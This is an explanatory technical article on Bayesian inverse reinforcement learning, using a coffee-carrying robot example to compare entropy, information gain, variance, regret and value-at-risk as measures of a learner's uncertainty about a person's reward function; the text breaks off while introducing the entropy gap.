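# Measuring a learner's uncertainty over reward functions, and the risks of overconfident beliefs

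## How a learner forms a belief about what a person wants

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what that person does. The system infers a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or course of behaviour, with higher numbers for those the person would rather have. Engineers often write this rule by hand for simple tasks, but doing so soon gets awkward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway. A designer might award a point whenever the car's speed gets closer to that of the traffic and deduct one whenever its speed moves further away. That rule omits how much room to leave in front and behind, and the designer has to weigh each added term against the others. Learning the rule from recordings of real drivers saves some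 of this work.

A learner can form a single best guess at the reward function or a belief, which is a probability distribution over all the candidates it considers. Unlike a single guess, a belief includes how sure the learner is. A narrow belief puts nearly all the probability on one candidate, while a broad one spreads it across many. Shannon entropy measures this spread in bits. A robot with a narrow, well-founded belief can proceed with its task, while one with a broad belief has reason to ask the person first. However, a belief can be narrow and still be wrong.

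### Why one candidate is not enough

A person's behaviour is rarely consistent with only one reward function. A function that gives zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes no action worse than another. Ambiguity remains even when such trivial functions are excluded. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes an expert whose preferred action leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A large reward at any one of the three would explain the preference.

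Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty about what a person wants. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations, and in practice the learner has only a few demonstrations. Many methods deal with the first problem by using a tie-breaking rule to select one candidate, whereas a belief keeps every candidate that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that a tie-breaking rule may discard the true reward function merely because it lacks the property the rule favours.

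*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) uses an example of this kind of ambiguity to motivate its work on assistive robots. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry a cup of coffee. The arm has many joints and the person is not skilled with the joystick, so the best they can manage is to keep the cup from turning over. The robot records a tilted cup, which the person may or may not have wanted.

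### One update by hand

A simplified version of the problem has two candidate reward functions, "keep the cup upright" and "pour the coffee", and two actions the person can take, "tilt slightly" and "flip over". The upright function scores the slight tilt 1 and the flip 0, and the pour function reverses those scores.

Before the person touches the joystick, the robot assigns a probability to each candidate. This starting distribution is called the prior, and here it is 50% each because the robot has no reason to favour either candidate.

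Next comes the human model, which is the robot's assumption about how a person with a given reward function behaves. A flawless person would always take the option with the highest reward. Since real people slip, the usual human model makes better options more likely without making them certain. It goes by the names softmax and Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

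The probability that a person with reward function $r$ chooses option $c$ is the exponential of $\beta$ times that option's reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over the choice set $\mathcal{C}$, the options the person could have chosen. The rationality parameter $\beta$ (beta) is zero or greater and sets how reliably the modelled person picks the better option.

The evidence is one demonstration, a slight tilt. With $\beta = 1$, a person who wants the cup upright tilts it slightly with probability $e^1/(e^1 + e^0) = 2.718/3.718$, or 0.731. For a person who wants the coffee poured, the slight tilt is the worse option, and its probability is $e^0/(e^0 + e^1) = 1/3.718$, or 0.269. Bayes' theorem then multiplies each prior by the matching probability and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

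$$P(r \mid c, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C})\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', \mathcal{C})\, P(r')}$$

| Candidate | Prior | Probability of "tilt slightly" | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep upright | 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.366 | 73% |
| Pour | 0.50 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 27% |

The robot now assigns a probability of 73% to upright. Its beliefs match the column of probabilities only because the priors were equal and the scores symmetrical. If the robot had begun with 90% on pour, the same tilt would have raised upright from 10% to about 23%, and pour would still be more likely.

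### What beta measures

At $\beta = 0$ the modelled person chooses at random, so the tilt carries no information and the belief stays at 50–50. At $\beta = 5$ the same tilt raises the probability of upright to 99.3%. As $\beta$ grows without limit, each choice rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better. The same demonstration can therefore support almost any degree of confidence, depending on the value of $\beta$, which the designer usually chooses. Chan and van der Schaar helpfully describe $\beta$ as confidence in the optimality of the demonstrator, since it is part of the learner's model and may not match the person. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard approaches use one fixed value for the overall noisiness of human feedback, and proposes varying it with the likely reliability of each piece of feedback.

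Beta also has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. If the rewards for upright and pour were 10 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, $\beta = 0.1$ would give the same 73%. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that, in general, choices identify only the product of $\beta$ and the reward scale, so a claim about the "right" value of $\beta$ is meaningless until someone fixes the scale. Experimenters can fix it by convention. For example, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses utility in multiples of a set number of tokens, which keeps the unit the same across games.

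Many formulas make better options more likely, and the softmax rule is used partly for convenience. Ramachandran and Amir say that the exponential form fits their assumptions and is easy to reason with. Others derive the rule from assumptions about choice. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) consider a person whose choices earn, on average, a reward within some margin of the best available. The softmax rule is the most random distribution that meets this condition, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower $\beta$. Pitis derives the softmax form from two requirements: better options get higher probability, and the relative odds of two options do not change when other options are added or removed. This result needs at least three options, because with only two, as in the coffee example, many other rules also meet the requirements. Pitis offers the requirements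 as principles for designing agents and does not claim that people obey them.

Softmax is known to go wrong when some options are paraphrases of one another, because it counts each one separately. If ten of eleven equally good answers paraphrase the same idea, that idea gets about 91% of the probability. The coffee robot has the same weakness. If its designer splits "tilt slightly" into "tilt slightly left" and "tilt slightly right" without changing the scores, a leftward tilt moves the probability of "upright" only to 67%, even though nothing about the person has changed.

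### Four assumptions behind the number

The 73% rests on four decisions that somebody made before the demonstration began.

The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions to which the learner gives any probability at all. The coffee robot's space contains two. If the person actually cares about getting the cup to the table quickly, no number of demonstrations will reveal it, because that reward function has a prior of zero and Bayes' theorem multiplies by the prior, so its probability stays at zero. Practical systems use far larger spaces. A common design scores behaviour as a weighted sum of features, $w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_k\phi_k$, where the features might be the angle of the cup, its speed and its distance from a laptop, and the learner has to infer the weights. This space contains infinitely many reward functions, but it can still leave out a concern that has no matching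 feature.

What a learner can infer from a choice also depends on the choice set, the options the person had, which enters the softmax formula through the denominator. Sometimes the set is explicit, as when a robot shows someone two movements and asks which is better. In a demonstration the set is implicit. It usually contains all the movements the person might have made, and the learner has to assume what those were. Jeon and colleagues apply the idea of an implicit choice more broadly. For example, a person who switches a robot off has chosen a future in which it stays where it is over one in which it carries on, and the robot can learn from that choice as it would from any other comparison. They also warn that because nobody observes an implicit set, the learner may assume the wrong one and draw worse inferences.

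The value of $\beta$ is a further assumption, for the reasons above.

Finally, the learner has to combine demonstrations, and the standard method is to multiply their probabilities. Each slight tilt multiplies the odds in favour of upright by $e$, about 2.7, so a second one raises the belief from 73% to 88%. Multiplying is correct only if the demonstrations are independent given the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir ensure this by assuming that the expert's policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) does not change with time or with what came before. That assumption fails for a newcomer to the joystick, whose hand is steadier on the tenth attempt than on the first, and for a person who is still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses the second case. It notes that softmax describes a failure to optimise a reward function and does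 not by itself describe learning, so its model adds the person's own estimate of the reward, which approaches the truth over time.

If no setting of the human model matches how the person's behaviour arises, the model is misspecified, but the calculation will still produce a belief.

### Doubt about the reward and noise in the person

The 27% figure is the robot's remaining probability that the person wants the coffee poured. Because the example is symmetric, it is also the probability that a person who wants the cup upright will flip it over anyway. More evidence reduces the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants, but it does not reduce the modelled person's unreliability.

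Suppose the person gives twenty demonstrations, fifteen slight tilts and five flips, which is about what the model predicts for someone who wants the cup upright. Each flip cancels the evidence from one tilt, which leaves ten tilts and odds of $e^{10}$, or roughly 22,000 to 1, that the person wants the cup upright. The robot is now almost certain of what the person wants, but it should still put the chance that the next demonstration is a flip at about 27%.

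Predictions of behaviour combine uncertainty about the reward function with randomness in the person's choices. Before any evidence, the robot gives a slight tilt a 50% chance. After one tilt, the prediction, averaged over both candidates, rises to 61%, and it can never exceed 73% however much the robot learns. Judging the robot only by how well it predicts the person's next move would therefore badly underestimate how much it knows about what the person wants. The same test can also overestimate a learner's knowledge, since it may predict a predictable person very well while several reward functions explain the behaviour equally well.

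### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Stuart Russell introduced the problem under that name in 1998, although control theorists had studied essentially the same question since the 1960s. Early methods returned one reward function. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir recast the task as Bayesian updating, which starts with a prior over reward functions, treats the expert's actions as evidence and returns a full distribution over reward functions.

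In their setting, the expert acts repeatedly rather than choosing once between two options, and each action affects what is possible afterwards. Their softmax formula therefore uses an action's optimal Q-value instead of its immediate reward. The Q-value is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the expert can expect from taking the action now and acting optimally from then on. An action that earns nothing immediately can still be likely if it leads to enough reward later. They suggest a uniform prior when almost nothing is known about the rewards, and a prior concentrated near zero when most states are expected to have little reward. One of their theorems shows that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, an earlier single-answer algorithm by Andrew Ng and Russell returns the peak of the belief under one such prior, which means the algorithm made an unstated assumption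 about priors.

They also prove that a learner that must settle on a policy now, and wants the best expected result, can plan for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. Two beliefs with the same mean are therefore interchangeable for this purpose, even if their spreads differ. The spread starts to matter when the learner can gather more evidence, or must guard against bad outcomes as well as do well on average.

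The rescaling step in Bayes' theorem is a sum of two numbers when there are two candidates, but it becomes an integral over every possible combination of feature weights when the weights are continuous. That integral can be solved exactly only in special cases, so researchers use two families of approximation.

Sampling methods draw reward functions in proportion to their probability. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, repeatedly proposes a neighbour of its current reward function and compares the two. It always moves if the neighbour is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's probability divided by the current one's. Because the algorithm uses only this ratio, the normalising integral cancels. After many steps, the visited reward functions approximate the belief. Most of the computation goes into the Q-values, since each proposed reward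 function requires solving a new planning problem, and a run may need thousands of proposals. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, which instead proposes Q-values and calculates the reward function they imply, which takes much less computation.

Variational methods replace the walk with a fitting problem. The designer picks a convenient family of distributions, such as bell curves, and the computer adjusts the mean and width until the curve lies as close as possible to the true belief. This works on much larger problems, and Chan and van der Schaar used it to infer reward functions from medical records. Their method reduces computation by keeping only a single estimate of the Q-values, but this makes it overconfident. Bajgar and colleagues measured the effect in 2026 on 100 small simulated grid worlds, with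 demonstrators who chose their actions by the softmax rule at $\beta = 2$. For each state, they checked whether the true reward lay inside the range to which the learner gave 90% probability. It did 89% of the time for ValueWalk and 90% for their own variational method, which keeps the uncertainty about Q-values, but only 52% for Chan and van der Schaar's method, even after tuning on separate grid worlds. The demonstrators behaved as the standard human model assumes people do, so the excess confidence came from the approximation alone.

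## Entropy and other measures of how confident the belief is

After one slight tilt of the cup, the coffee robot gives "keep upright" a probability of 73% and "pour" 27%. Shannon entropy turns a list of probabilities like this into a single number:

$$H = -\sum_{r} P(r)\,\log_2 P(r)$$

The term $-\log_2 P(r)$ measures how surprising it would be to learn that $r$ is the true reward function. Its unit is the bit, which is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. A candidate with a probability of 50% has 1 bit of surprise, one with 25% has 2 bits, and one with 100% has none. Entropy is the average surprise, with each candidate weighted by its probability.

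For the coffee robot, upright carries 0.45 bits and pour carries 1.89, so the entropy is 0.731 × 0.45 + 0.269 × 1.89, or 0.84 bits. Before the tilt, with both candidates at 50%, it was 1 bit, the maximum for two candidates. Certainty would bring it to 0. The maximum grows with the number of candidates, since $n$ equally likely candidates give $\log_2 n$ bits. Entropy falls slowly at first. The first tilt removes only 0.16 bits, while the second, which raises the belief in upright to 88%, removes about twice as much.

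A belief that puts 73% on pour has the same entropy, 0.84 bits, because the formula doesn't depend on which candidate gets which probability. Low entropy therefore can't show that a belief is correct. Judging that requires an outside standard, such as the belief an ideal learner would form from the same evidence.

Good evidence can raise entropy. Suppose the robot had started with a 90% probability on pour and 10% on upright, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. A slight tilt raises the probability of upright to 23% and the entropy to 0.78 bits. If the person does want the cup upright, the robot's belief has become less confident but more accurate.

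### Choosing the next question

Entropy does fall on average, if the learner's model is right. Expected information gain is the size of that average fall for a particular question $q$, taken over the possible answers $a$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(r) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H(r \mid a, q)$$

Suppose the robot, with its belief at 73%, considers watching another demonstration. It expects to see a slight tilt with probability 61%, which would leave 0.53 bits of entropy, and a flip with probability 39%, which would return it to an even split and 1 bit. The average is 0.71 bits, down from 0.84 now, so the expected gain is 0.13 bits.

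The same quantity has another form, which is often easier to compute. It equals the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy the answer would still have if the robot already knew the reward function. The subtracted part is the person's own noise. Here are three questions the robot could ask at 73%, with $\beta = 1$:

| Question | Entropy of the predicted answer | Part due to the person's noise | Expected information gain |
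|---|---|---|---|
| Another demonstration: slight tilt or flip? | 0.97 bits | 0.84 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Which of two recordings is better: a level carry, or emptying the cup into a bowl? (Scores of 3 and 0 under upright, 0 and 3 under pour) | 0.87 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.59 bits |
| Should the robot go round the chair on the left or the right? (Equal scores under both) | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |

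The robot should show the recordings because their scores lie further apart, so the person will rarely pick the wrong one. The answer to the chair question is the hardest to predict, but the robot would learn nothing from it.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to whole demonstrations. The learner picks a starting position in a small grid world, and the answer is the path the expert takes from there. In one world, the learner doesn't know the rewards for mud, water and lava, and at one stage a demonstration from the bottom right corner is expected to give the most information about all three. The calculation covers only the next question, so the learner may miss a pair of questions that would be useful together.

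It also inherits any fault in the belief. In 2026 work on variational methods, Bajgar and colleagues let several learners choose up to 30 starting positions in random grid worlds. Their method nearly matched a sampling method that approximates the belief closely. The method of Chan and van der Schaar, whose intervals were too narrow in the tests described earlier, stopped improving after 10 queries.

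### Continuous rewards

When a reward can take any value on a scale, the learner holds a density $p(x)$ instead of a list of probabilities, and differential entropy replaces the sum with an integral:

$$h = -\int p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)\,dx$$

The formula for differential entropy looks almost the same as the one for discrete entropy, but its result can be zero or negative even when the robot is uncertain. Suppose the robot believes that the reward for a level cup lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The density is 1 throughout and its logarithm is 0, so the differential entropy is 0 bits, although the robot is far from certain. If the robot narrows the range to between 0 and 0.5, the density doubles to 2 and the entropy falls to −1 bit. The entropy can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, and wherever it does, its contribution is negative.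 As the robot approaches complete certainty, the entropy falls toward minus infinity.

The entropy also depends on the scale of the rewards. If an engineer multiplies every reward by 10 and divides $\beta$ by 10, the human model makes the same predictions, but a reward that ranged from 0 to 1 now ranges from 0 to 10, and its entropy rises by $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Doubling the scale adds 1 bit for each reward, so a belief about 100 separate rewards gains 100 bits of entropy even though the robot's knowledge stays the same.

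Differences in entropy don't have this problem, because rescaling the reward shifts the entropy before and after an observation by the same amount. Expected information gain and comparisons between learners that use the same scale are therefore still meaningful for continuous rewards. An entropy figure such as "12 bits of uncertainty" means little by itself when the reward is continuous.

### Estimating entropy from samples

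Sampling methods return a collection of reward functions but no formula for the density, so the entropy has to be estimated from the samples. In the 2025 study, Bajgar and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour estimator with $K = 5$, which finds the distance from each sampled reward function to the fifth-closest other sample. A short distance means the samples are crowded there, so the density is high. The estimator averages the logarithms of these local densities and reverses the sign to give an estimate of the entropy.

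The estimator works poorly when there are many rewards to learn, because samples in a space with many dimensions are nearly all far apart. The researchers saw this happen in a 10-by-10 grid world with an independent reward in each cell, which makes a 100-dimensional space. There they calculated the mean and covariance of the samples and used the entropy of a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with the same values:

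$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\big((2\pi e)^d \det \Sigma\big)$$

In this formula, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, whose determinant measures the volume over which the belief spreads. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, so if the covariance is exact, the formula can only overstate the belief's entropy. The error can be large. If a belief about one reward has two narrow peaks, at −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, its true entropy is about −0.3 bits, but the formula gives 4.4 bits.

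Sampling is another source of error. The covariance matrix for 100 rewards has 5,050 distinct entries, and the study estimated them from about 500 retained samples. It also kept the nearest-neighbour estimator for an 8-by-8 world with 64 unknown rewards, already a large number of dimensions for that estimator. The entropy curves are therefore more useful for ranking methods within one world than for measuring absolute uncertainty.

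### Variance and covariance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret than entropy because it is in the same units as the reward. Chan and van der Schaar store a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, so a user can see where the demonstrations have left the reward uncertain. They give medicine as an example of where this helps, because a medical algorithm should not act on rewards it has barely learned.

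Separate variances can hide what the learner knows about how rewards relate to each other. Suppose the robot knows that a level carry is worth exactly 1 more than a tilted one, but has little idea of the overall level, so each reward has a standard deviation of 10. The variance of a difference between $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

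The covariance here is 100, so the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 200 = 0, and there is no uncertainty about which carry is better. A learner that stored only the two variances would set the covariance to zero, calculate a standard deviation of about 14 for the difference, and treat the two carries as almost equally likely to be better.

Uncertainties about different Q-values are normally correlated in reward learning. Bajgar et al. (2026) point out that adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state leaves the probability of a demonstration unchanged, so demonstrations inform the learner about differences between actions but not about the overall level. Q-values along a path also depend on one another, since each includes the value of what comes next. The paper's method therefore stores the correlations between Q-values as well as the uncertainty in each one.

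Covariance matrices are hard to compare directly, so researchers reduce each one to a single number. The trace adds up the variances, the determinant measures volume, and the spectral norm is the variance in the most uncertain direction. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar summaries to choose the environment for the next demonstrations. Its selection rule favours an environment that would supply a lot of information in directions where the learner has collected little. The paper proves a theorem about this rule with the spectral norm, and the theorem also holds with the trace or the logarithm of a determinant.

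### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the robot has ruled out pouring and is left with two candidates, the upright function $R$, which scores the slight tilt 1 and the flip 0, and the doubled function $2R$, which scores them 2 and 0. With each at 50%, the belief has 1 bit of entropy, the same as when the robot was evenly split between upright and pour. But the robot now knows what to do, because keeping the cup upright is best under both functions.

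Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour alone. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is one. Another is potential-based shaping, which adds a term that depends on where each step begins and ends:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. For example, an engineer might give states a higher potential the closer the cup is to the table, so that the robot gains a bonus for moving the cup closer and loses it for moving the cup away. Each step adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the next step, after discounting, subtracts the same amount, so over a long run the added terms cancel except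 for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The total reward for every behaviour from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of scaling, shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the action's average reward. If the robot only needs the best policies to remain best, many more changes are harmless, including some that reorder the bad ones.

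Shaping moves the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change, and no number of demonstrations can separate the original function from the shaped one. If a belief is split evenly between them, its 1 bit of entropy will remain. Scaling does change the probabilities when $\beta$ is fixed. A person with reward function $R$ tilts slightly 73% of the time, and a person with $2R$ does so 88% of the time. If the belief is split evenly between $R$ and $2R$, another demonstration has an expected information gain of about 0.03 bits. A robot that asks questions to reduce reward entropy could ask many about a distinction that would never change what it does.

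Entropy over rewards is still useful when the goal is to understand the reward function itself. Bajgar and colleagues give the example of studying the motives of mice in a maze. Entropy over rewards is also useful when the robot will work somewhere else, because reward functions that recommend the same behaviour in one kitchen may recommend different behaviour in another.

### Uncertainty about what the expert would do

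A learner can instead measure its uncertainty about actions. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a learner can be very unsure of the reward and still know what to do, for instance in a state with only one available action. In their method, each candidate reward function implies a probability that the expert takes a given action in a given state, so a belief over reward functions implies a distribution over that probability. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, partly to avoid the awkward properties of differential entropy, and calculate the Shannon entropy across the bins. They then average this entropy over the actions in each state and ask the expert what to do in the state with the highest average.

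The method's results depended heavily on how the rewards were related. In a 15-by-15 grid world where the learner only had to locate a goal, the method needed about a third as many demonstrations as random questions to reach the same error. In a 10-by-10 world with a separate reward for every cell, it had no apparent advantage, because learning about one cell revealed little about the others.

This measure reflects behaviour more closely than entropy over rewards does, but it depends on the action probabilities of the noisy expert, whose reliability varies with the scale of the rewards. In the example of $R$ and $2R$, the expert chooses a slight tilt with probability 0.73 under $R$ and 0.88 under $2R$. With ten bins, these probabilities fall into different bins, so the measure gives 1 bit, the same as entropy over rewards.

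Bajgar and colleagues make a similar objection in the 2025 study, with a less convincing example. In one state, the learner knows that the first action is best but not whether its reward is 5 or 7. In the other, either of two actions might be better. They calculate an entropy of 1.0 for the first state and 0.86 for the second, so the learner would ask in the wrong one. But the expert's probability of taking the known best action is above 0.999 whether the reward is 5 or 7. With ten bins, both probabilities would fall in the same bin, the first state's entropy would be 0, and the learner would ask in the right state. Their general point still holds, since $R$ and $2R$ remain distinct after binning.

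Kweon and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler measure that fails more badly. It chooses demonstrations by the entropy of the predicted action, which is the first column of numbers in the table of questions above. It doesn't subtract the person's noise, so it would favour the chair question. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a grid world with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave, where no action makes any difference and the expert chooses at random. The learner using this measure chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful. With information gain about either the reward or the regret, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 steps in all 16 runs.

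A more direct approach is to measure uncertainty about whether each action is optimal. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates a belief about this for the actions along the agent's path and requests feedback where the entropy is high. It finds conventional Shannon entropy unsuitable for this and uses a "one-vs-all" version instead.

### Uncertainty about how much the robot could lose

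None of the entropies take account of stakes. A doubt about which side of a chair to pass counts the same as an equal doubt about whether to pour hot coffee. Regret does distinguish them. It is the reward lost by following the robot's policy instead of the best policy for the true reward function. The robot doesn't know the true function, but it can calculate the loss under each candidate:

$$\text{loss}(\pi, r) = V_r^{*} - V_r^{\pi}$$

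where $V_r^{\pi}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under $r$, and $V_r^{*}$ is the most that any policy can. Expected regret is the average of these losses, weighted by the belief. If the coffee robot decides to keep the cup upright after one tilt, it loses nothing with probability 73% and 1 unit with probability 27%, so its expected regret is 0.27. In the case of $R$ and $2R$ it is 0, which matches the absence of any real decision.

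An average can hide a rare but very large loss, so value-at-risk uses a high percentile of the possible losses instead. The 95% value-at-risk is the smallest loss that the robot has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it for each state by sampling reward functions from the belief, calculating the policy's loss under each one and sorting the losses. They add a margin for sampling error, ask for a demonstration in the state with the highest estimate, and stop once the estimates for all states are below a chosen limit.

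The two measures respond differently as the coffee robot sees more slight tilts:

| Slight tilts seen | Probability of upright | Entropy | Expected regret | 95% value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 bits | 0.27 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.53 bits | 0.12 | 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.28 bits | 0.05 | 0 |

Expected regret declines steadily, while value-at-risk stays at 1 until the probability of upright passes 95%, then drops to 0. If the loss from being wrong were 1,000, expected regret at that point would be 47, but value-at-risk would still drop to 0 because the remaining 4.7% probability lies beyond the cut-off.

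In 8-by-8 grid worlds, Brown and colleagues found that their risk-based method reduced the robot's losses faster than the entropy method of Lopes and colleagues. In an example that shows why, the entropy method kept asking about several states from which the robot could not avoid a neighbouring type of cell with an unknown reward. The risk-based method moved on to a state where the answer could change the robot's path. In simulated table-setting tasks, the 95% figure stayed above the worst actual placement error, averaged over 100 trials, and moved closer to it with more demonstrations. The demonstrations were synthetic, so the test didn't include people whose behaviour the model fits badly.

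In another of their comparisons, where a person marks the good and bad parts of a robot's movement, information gain about the reward reduced losses slightly more per question than value-at-risk did. But choosing each question took 866 seconds on average, compared with 0.01 seconds for value-at-risk.

Raw losses are hard to interpret because they carry the arbitrary units of the reward function. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing by the best achievable return, so that a value-at-risk of 5% means the policy very probably comes within 5% of the optimum. This removes the effect of scaling but makes the measure depend on constant shifts. If the best return is 10 and the policy loses 0.5, the loss is 5%. Adding a constant that raises all returns by 90 turns the same loss into 0.5%, although the preferences haven't changed. The percentage is meaningless when the best return is zero or negative.

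A state's risk may also be high because of a decision made later. Bajgar and colleagues describe a robot that meets two forks in sequence and doesn't know the right turn at either. The right turn earns 2 at the first fork and 10 at the second, and the wrong turn loses the same amount. With a discount of 0.9, a robot that chooses at random earns on average 11 less than the best possible return if it starts at the first fork, and 10 less if it starts at the second, so value-at-risk is higher at the first. If the robot is equally likely to start at either, its expected regret is 10.5. Learning the right turn at the first fork reduces that only to 9.5, whereas learning it at the second reduces it to 1.

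Choosing the question that most reduces expected regret would avoid this error, but the learner would have to update its belief and plan again for every possible answer. The researchers considered using information gain about the total regret instead, but that has a flaw too. Suppose a robot can take a safe action that earns 0 or one of two others, and it knows that one of those earns 50 and the other loses 100, but not which is which. It sensibly takes the safe action, and its regret is exactly 50 whichever of the other two is the good one. Because the robot is already certain of its regret, a question can't give it any information about that regret, so it never asks which action is which, even though the answer would let it earn 50.

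Their solution compares the robot's action with each alternative and labels the action correct, approximately correct or not correct in each comparison. It selects demonstrations for the information they give about these labels. The target is a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that its regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ according to the belief. They prove that until the learner reaches this target, some demonstration always offers at least a minimum amount of information. Since the initial entropy of the labels is finite, the learner must eventually reach the target.

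The proof mainly rules out getting stuck forever, as happened in the jail. For the 10-by-10 world, with five actions, $\beta = 4$ and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion demonstrations. In the experiment, a version that gave more weight to the robot's most-visited states reached the target by step 50. The researchers don't claim their bound is tight.

In the same experiment, the choice of measure mattered when the robot could start in only two places, because much of the grid was then irrelevant to it. Learners that targeted reward entropy or value-at-risk reduced uncertainty about rewards well but had higher regret than the one that targeted the weighted labels. In the 8-by-8 world, where the robot could start anywhere, the three approaches performed about equally well, and reward entropy was a good substitute for regret.

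| Measure | What it takes in | Units | A case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | The probabilities of separate candidates | Bits | An even split between $R$ and $2R$ gives 1 bit, though the best action is the same |
| Differential entropy | A density over continuous rewards | Bits, relative to the reward scale | Doubling the scale of 100 rewards adds 100 bits |
| Expected information gain about the reward | The belief, a possible question and the human model | Bits | It is positive for a question that only separates $R$ from $2R$ |
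| Variance | The density of one reward | Squared reward units | Two rewards can each vary widely while their difference is known exactly |
| Covariance | The joint density of several rewards | Squared reward units | Two narrow peaks can have the same covariance as one broad bell |
| Entropy over the expert's action probabilities | The range of probabilities the belief implies for each action | Bits, relative to the bins | $R$ and $2R$ can fall into different bins |
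| Entropy of the predicted action | One averaged prediction for each state | Bits | It is highest where all actions are equally good |
| Expected regret | The belief and the robot's policy | Reward units | A certain loss of 1 scores the same as a 1% chance of losing 100 |
| 95% value-at-risk | The belief and the robot's policy | Reward units, or a percentage | It ignores a loss of any size with a probability below 5% |
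| Information gain about total regret | The belief, the policy and a possible question | Bits | It is 0 when the robot knows it is losing exactly 50 |

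## Comparing the belief with that of an ideal learner

The measures so far describe a learner's belief, but none of them shows how much confidence the evidence supports. Suppose the coffee robot gives "keep upright" a probability of 99.3%, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.06 bits. If the person chooses by the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, that belief is right after five slight tilts in a row. After one tilt, it is far too confident, because the evidence supports only 73%. Likewise, an entropy of 1 bit is right before the first demonstration but too cautious after the fifth.

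Researchers use an ideal learner as the standard. This is an imaginary second learner that starts from the same prior and sees the same evidence as the actual learner, but knows a fact that the actual learner has wrong, such as the person's $\beta$ or the movements available to the person. Since everything else is the same, any difference between the two beliefs comes from that fact.

An ideal learner can still be uncertain. In their 2024 work on ValueWalk, Bajgar and colleagues used 50 steps of demonstrations in a 3-by-3 grid world whose goal had a reward of 10. Even the near-exact belief left some probability on a negative reward at the goal, because reaching the goal ended the episode and the expert might have gone there to escape worse rewards elsewhere.

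Sometimes even a learner with the right human model can learn almost nothing from the evidence. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers who planned well ahead. These drivers merged in much the same way under all four candidate reward functions, so a learner that knew how they planned gained less than 0.01 of a possible 2 bits of information about the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accounts for this limit by defining the best possible learner as the one that earns the highest expected return given its remaining uncertainty about the reward.

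### The entropy gap

The entropy gap compares the confidence of the two learners:

$$\text{entropy gap} = H(\text{actual belief}) - H(\text{ideal belief})$$

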